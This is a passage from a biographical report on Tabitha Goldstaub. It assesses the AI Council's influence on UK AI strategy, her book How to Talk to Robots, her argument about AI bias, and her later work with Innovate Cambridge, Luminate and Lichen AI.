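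Neither statement is independent. The Office for AI published the strategy, so the officials who praised the Council's work in it had helped organise that work. Smith was thanking volunteers her department was about to let go. But the officials knew what they had used, which included the Roadmap's arguments as well as the survey's figures.

The government committed to a strategy soon after the Roadmap, which fits the claim that the Council got it started. But the House of Lords Liaison Committee had also called for a five-year AI strategy in December 2020, and Scotland was already working on its own. On regulation, ministers had agreed with the Lords in 2018, before the Council had any members, that a blanket law on AI would be inappropriate and that each sector's own regulator should deal with AI. This was still the government's starting point in 2021, when it promised to look at the question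 again. The Lords' advice and the Council's were also connected, because Tim Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 Lords inquiry, was an outside contributor to the Roadmap.

Much of the Roadmap's content was widely agreed too. A month after it appeared, *Transforming our world with AI* (2021), from the national research funder UKRI, made similar points about skills, data and computing power. *Priorities for the National AI Strategy* (2021), from BCS, the professional body for computing, called for public trust, a diverse profession and accessible AI qualifications, which closely match the three recommendations above. Because so many organisations gave similar advice, it is hard to credit any one of them with the result.

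Ministers left out the Council's unusual requests, which were the academy, the tracking and the bill. They kept the parts that continued existing policy, including a central place for the Turing Institute. They also wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people in every area) that does not share human aims, a subject the Roadmap does not discuss.

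The Council probably hastened the strategy and gave officials evidence and contacts they would otherwise have lacked. There is much less sign that it changed what ministers were willing to do. In the strategy, ministers promised to "renew and strengthen" the Council so that it could hold them to account for carrying out the plan, but they closed the Council 21 months later.

The Roadmap attracted little published criticism. Clifford Chance called its proposals "deeply ambitious". Lawrence, who had helped write the Roadmap, made a more searching criticism of the policy that followed. In *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief on the government's next plan, he, Neff and two colleagues argued that AI policy was not meeting social needs as it should. They thought the government had to do more than increase the supply of new AI, and should start from the problems that people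 wanted it to solve.

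## How to Talk to Robots, her public views and her work since 2022

Goldstaub's first book, *How To Talk To Robots* (2020), introduces AI to women who felt that the technology industry had shut them out. In it, she tried to give adults the same basic sense of AI that the Council's Roadmap, ten weeks later, recommended for every child leaving school.

### The book

In an interview, Brummell's *Future force* (2021), Goldstaub traced the idea to 2018. She had seen statistics showing that 1.5 million people in England were at risk of losing their jobs to AI, and that 70 per cent of them were women. The figures match an estimate that the Office for National Statistics published in March 2019, but that estimate covered jobs in which machines might take over some of the tasks, which is much less alarming than losing the job.

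She gave a talk on the subject to creative women at *Riposte* magazine, and told Metcalf that she became "quite tearful" when she saw that none of them knew AI threatened their work. Michelle Kane, the publicity director of HarperCollins, was in the audience and persuaded her to write a book. Because of her dyslexia, Goldstaub had never thought of writing one, but the idea of women carrying it in their bags as a handbook, and of the clothes chain Topshop selling it, won her over.

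Fourth Estate, part of HarperCollins, published *How to Talk to Robots* as a 256-page hardback on 29 October 2020, with the subtitle *A Girls' Guide to a Future Dominated by AI*. Biographies from the foundation Luminate and Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy date the book to 2021, probably because the paperback came out that year. Other biographies and Goldstaub's own website, How To Talk To Robots, give the subtitle as "a World Dominated by AI". This report uses the publisher's wording.

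The book opens with a short history of AI that concentrates on women whose work other histories had neglected. Goldstaub then talks to the technology journalist Karen Hao about how AI works and why it sometimes fails. Next, she interviews women who use AI or think about it in their own fields, including the novelist Jeanette Winterson, the mathematician Hannah Fry, the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox and Sharmadean Reid, who had founded Future Girl Corp with her. She follows the interviews with practical advice and a long list of books, films and courses. Goldstaub uses everyday examples, such as photo filters, online job applications and apps for seeing a doctor, and covers the risks of AI as well as its possible benefits in medicine, education and climate policy.

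Goldstaub told Metcalf and Brummell that beginners should switch on Siri or Alexa and get used to talking to it, then find a podcast they liked, and join a local group or start one and invite an AI expert to speak. She also advised them to learn to protect their data. She told Metcalf that people have "a legal right to an explanation" and a right to know how much data companies such as Facebook hold on them. She was right about the data, as anyone in the UK can ask an organisation for a copy of what it holds on them. The right to an explanation is narrower than she implied. It mainly covers important decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, and lawyers have long disagreed about how much an organisation has to explain.

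The book's advice to start talking to an Amazon voice assistant is also somewhat at odds with its advice to guard personal data. Getting used to a voice assistant does make AI less intimidating, but it teaches very little about the software that sorts job applications, which matters more to her argument. This advice has dated more than the book's questions about data, because the book came out two years before ChatGPT made talking to a computer ordinary.

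The publisher quotes the Financial Times as calling the book "a fun and accessible primer to artificial intelligence" that takes on the "tech bros". Most of the other praise comes from people who were new to the subject, like the intended readers. The broadcaster Chris Evans said no book had taught him more about AI, and a listener to his radio station compared it to the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. This is decent evidence that the book was readable. Few specialists seem to have reviewed it, so there is little published opinion on its accuracy. Goldstaub gives proceeds from the book to Rosa, a charitable fund that supports projects for women.

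### Her argument about bias

Goldstaub had been making the book's main argument since at least 2017. It starts from the fact that machine learning systems find patterns in examples rather than follow rules that developers write out. In an Evening Standard interview that year, she compared AI to a child that learns from what it hears, and said that people who train it on racist and sexist information should not be surprised by the result.

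The argument also concerns the examples that systems learn from. Records of past decisions often show employers, banks and doctors treating women in ways they should not have. Other data leave women out, a problem that the writer Caroline Criado Perez has documented. A system that learns from either kind of data will tend to repeat the pattern. Goldstaub told Metcalf that the skew towards men was changing, thanks to research by women like Criado Perez.

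Goldstaub thinks AI will often make existing prejudice worse. She told the Guardian in May 2017 that biases already in society would be "exacerbated or reinforced". There are good reasons to expect this. A prejudiced manager at a large company sees only some of the job applicants, but one piece of software can screen them all, and the next version may learn from its decisions.

A case at Amazon fits the argument. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and that the tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers corrected that fault but could not rule out that the tool would discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned it.

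Goldstaub concluded from this that more women should build AI and question it. The Guardian ran her comments under the headline "Sexist robots can be stopped by women who work in AI" and described her as leading a campaign to bring more women into the field.

But a team of women who trained a recruiting tool on Amazon's CVs would have got much the same tool. To correct it, somebody has to measure how the results differ between groups, find better data, change what the system predicts or decide not to use it. This takes skill, time and authority, which a company does not acquire just by hiring different people. Goldstaub told Brummell that data are skewed towards men because technology teams are mostly white men, which is only partly right. Developers choose which data to use, and a more varied team might choose better, but developers did not create the hiring records of the previous decade.

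A more varied group of people can notice faults. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at MIT, began studying face-analysis software after a program failed to detect her own dark-skinned face. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong up to 35 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The companies improved their systems after the results came out. But Buolamwini tested the systems from outside the companies, so her work is better support for Goldstaub's call for women to question AI than for her call for women to build it.

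Goldstaub does not seem to have answered the objection directly. Speakers Associates, the agency that sells her talks, now says her argument is about who governs AI and denies that it is a "diversity exercise". This version is better because someone with authority over a system can order the tests or cancel the project. However, the wording is the agency's, and its customers are company boards.

### AI literacy, regulation and catastrophic risk

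Goldstaub has spoken most often about public understanding of AI. In 2017 she chaired a discussion at the DLD technology conference called "Fixing Education For The AI Age". By 2021 she wanted AI in the school curriculum, so that children would learn to ask questions and apply what they knew to an unpredictable future. "Forget learning about the Tudors!" she told Metcalf. The remark was hardly a considered policy, and the Tudors were a poor example, since history lessons are one place where children learn to question what they read.

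She also briefly told Brummell that public discussion should include women with little education or poor jobs, because data collection could affect them very differently from the way it affects working women in rich countries. This goes beyond the usual case for getting more graduates into technology companies.

She has said very little about regulation in her own name. She does not seem to have stated publicly whether the UK should pass a general law on AI, or how strict it should be. Her comment about a right to an explanation was about existing law. The whole Council proposed the Public Interest Data Bill, and the April 2023 briefing that called for testing models before their release had four other authors. When she joined Luminate's board, its chief executive, Stephen King, said that her insight would help with the rules needed to keep generative AI from becoming a "turbo charger for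 hate and disinformation", but his statement is not evidence of her own position.

Her closest comment on catastrophic risk comes from the same 2021 interviews. Metcalf mentioned someone who believed AI was the biggest threat to the next generation. Goldstaub replied that this was why schools should teach it, and that people couldn't escape AI, so they should make it work for them "rather than feeling threatened by it". Brummell printed almost the same words, so the two articles may well draw on a single conversation.

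The reply concerns how people should prepare for AI and how they should feel about it. She did not discuss whether people might lose control of very capable systems, or whether somebody might use one to cause mass deaths. She did not discuss these dangers in 2017 either, when she complained about newspapers' *Terminator* pictures. She has probably thought about them, since she chaired the Council until June 2023, by which time ministers were taking them seriously. But she does not seem to have published an opinion, and these two remarks are not enough to infer one from.

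### Innovate Cambridge

Goldstaub's main job after CognitionX was in regional economic policy. The University of Cambridge, its commercial arm Cambridge Enterprise and the investor Cambridge Innovation Capital launched Innovate Cambridge in September 2022 to agree a plan for the area's science and technology companies. On 8 December the University of Cambridge (2022) announced Goldstaub as Innovate Cambridge's executive director and the former minister David Willetts as chair of its steering committee. She was still chairing the AI Council for her first six months in the role.

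The same announcement named the first 100 organisations to sign a charter supporting the project, including AstraZeneca, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm. In the year before its October 2023 summit, Innovate Cambridge conducted more than 70 interviews, ran at least ten workshops and public meetings, and surveyed over 250 people, according to Cambridge Network's *2023 Innovate Cambridge Summit* (2023). The number of signatories passed 200.

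Goldstaub and her colleagues presented the resulting strategy to more than 400 people on 11 October 2023. According to Cambridge Enterprise's *Innovate Cambridge 2023* (2023), the strategy's three goals were to help the area's companies and researchers do better, make sure local people benefited, and form partnerships with other regions. Kuchler (2023) reported in the Financial Times that the strategy aimed, by 2035, to more than double Cambridge's 23 "unicorns", which are private start-ups worth over $1 billion, and to double its number of multinational companies to 40.

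The obstacles were mostly physical. Cambridge was short of water and transport, and residents opposed new housing. Innovate Cambridge calculated that disputes could delay almost a million square metres of planned laboratories and offices. It could press for decisions but not make them, so Goldstaub was again bringing people together without authority over them.

Partnering with other regions was the most original part of the plan. Andy Neely, a senior figure at the university, told Kuchler that Cambridge was a tenth of the size of Silicon Valley and could not grow tenfold, and that he did not think people wanted it to. The UK would therefore have to compete through larger areas. That month Innovate Cambridge joined with ID Manchester, an innovation district that the University of Manchester is developing with the property company Bruntwood SciTech. According to Bdaily's *Cambridge and Manchester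 launch new innovation cluster to boost investment* (2023), the two hoped to attract investment to both cities and help their companies grow. The partnership outlasted Goldstaub's time in charge, and in 2025 the Centre for Science and Policy used it as a case study at its annual conference.

Kathryn Chapman succeeded Goldstaub as executive director in August 2024. UKTN's *Innovate Cambridge appoints new executive director* covered the appointment on 30 August. Chapman, a molecular bioscientist, had directed innovation at the Babraham Research Campus near Cambridge. Goldstaub became a non-executive director, a board member who oversees an organisation without managing it.

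Cambridge Enterprise's *Innovate Cambridge appoints Kathryn Chapman to lead mission to amplify world-leading innovation* credited Innovate Cambridge's success under Goldstaub with securing three more years of funding. Cambridge Enterprise had helped to found Innovate Cambridge, so it was unlikely to criticise her. But the funding is a real result, and so is getting 200 organisations with different interests to support one plan, even if signing a charter commits a company to little.

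It is much harder to tell whether the plan has made Cambridge more prosperous. A count from about 2025 put the number of unicorns at 24, one more than in 2023, but two years is too short to judge a target for 2035, and most of what makes a start-up valuable is outside a regional body's control. Chapman kept the ambition but changed the measures. According to Cambridge Enterprise's *Innovation blueprint* (2024), Innovate Cambridge proposed at the October 2024 summit to double, within ten years, the venture capital local start-ups received, the number of new science companies and the rate at which the area produced unicorns.

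### The Cambridge Pledge and Luminate

Innovate Cambridge announced a charity called the Cambridge Pledge at the 2024 summit, and Goldstaub sits on its board. Cambridge is one of the most unequal cities in the UK, and the 2023 strategy had promised that local people would share in the city's growth. The charity asks entrepreneurs either to give money now or to promise at least 5 per cent of their future wealth, according to Cambridge Network's *Cambridge entrepreneurs address city's inequality with pioneering £multimillion 'pay-it-forward' initiative*. It plans to spend the money on homelessness, children in care, education and health, mainly through investments that should both do good and earn a financial return.

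The scheme's obvious weakness is that founders who promise a share of future wealth may wait years for it, and some will never have any. Sara Allen, who runs the charity, acknowledged this risk in the BBC's *Entrepreneurs pledge wealth to tackle inequality in city*, but was confident that Cambridge's record of successful companies would make up for the failures. To avoid waiting, she aimed to raise £2 million by the end of 2025 for a first set of investments, as part of a £10 million fundraising campaign supported by the city council. It is not clear how much Goldstaub was involved in designing the scheme, which Innovate Cambridge announced two months after Chapman's appointment.

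Luminate is a more political organisation. According to Alliance magazine's *Global leaders join Luminate board*, the foundation wants people to be able to take part in public life, challenge power safely and find information they can trust. Its announcement of Goldstaub's appointment is undated but describes her as the former chair of the AI Council and current executive director of Innovate Cambridge, so she must have joined between the summer of 2023 and August 2024. King wanted her expertise for the foundation's work on making large technology companies put society's interests ahead of profit.

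Her role at Luminate is quite different from her role on the AI Council, which had to promote AI as well as advise on it. The two roles are compatible, since a person can want businesses to use AI and also want somebody to restrain the companies that sell it. Still, she is freer to criticise those companies at Luminate than she was on the Council, where DeepMind and Microsoft had seats.

### Lichen AI and her current posts

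Goldstaub has also gone back to running a company, Lichen AI, which she co-founded. Its software aims to automate parts of two stages of product development, so that companies are more likely to "build things people really want", as her website puts it. The first stage is requirements capture, in which developers find out what future users need and write it down before they build anything. The second is evaluation, in which they check whether the product, once in use, does what those users wanted.

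Both stages have a long history in software, and teams often do them badly. The work may connect with her argument about bias, because a team could ask women during requirements capture whether a system would work for them. But Goldstaub describes the company in terms of useful products and does not mention bias. Neither her website nor her profile on Intro, a service that sells video calls with experts, names a customer or explains how the software works, so it is too early to judge.

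The Intro profile also mentions that she is turning *How to Talk to Robots* into a reality television show, but gives no broadcaster or date.

Her official biographies are unreliable about her current roles. The Bennett School still lists her as chairing the AI Council and running Innovate Cambridge. Constellation Research, a technology research firm, gives her title as chair of the Council but calls her its former chair in the text below. The Centre for Science and Policy lists her as a non-executive director of Innovate Cambridge in the heading but as executive director in the next paragraph.

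The best recent source on her current roles is Speakers Associates, which by August 2026 was taking bookings for her talks in 2027. It lists the Luminate board and the non-executive post at Innovate Cambridge as current. The evidence for her work at Lichen AI and her seat on the board of the Cambridge Pledge comes mainly from her own profile, but nothing suggests that she has left either. She also advises businesses, governments and philanthropists on AI, and sells 15-minute video calls through Intro for $250.

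### Earlier advisory posts and honours

While she chaired the AI Council, Goldstaub sat on the government's Digital Economy Council and on the board of techUK, a trade association. The techUK post was another overlap between her public role and the industry, since techUK lobbies ministers for its members. She advised the Alan Turing Institute and TeensInAI. She also chaired the advisory board for an Ada Lovelace Institute study, run with the Health Foundation, of how data-driven systems affected health and social inequalities after Covid-19. At various times she also advised the computer maker Raspberry Pi, the news company Tortoise Media, the technology companies Carbon Re and Monumo, and Cambridge Innovation Capital, which later helped found Innovate Cambridge. In 2017 she co-founded Project Placed, which paired university students with businesses for practical experience.

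The Women's Engineering Society gave Goldstaub its Amy Johnson Inspiration Award in October 2018. The award is for a non-engineer who has done a great deal for diversity in engineering, and the society cited her use of prominent roles with the government and the Mayor of London's office to promote diversity in technology. The AI Council had no other members yet, so the society was honouring her campaigning rather than the Council's work. In the 2022 New Year Honours she became a Member of the Order of the British Empire (MBE) "for services to the Artificial Intelligence sector". Her website links the honour to her work on the AI Council and the Digital Economy Council, though the official citation mentions neither.
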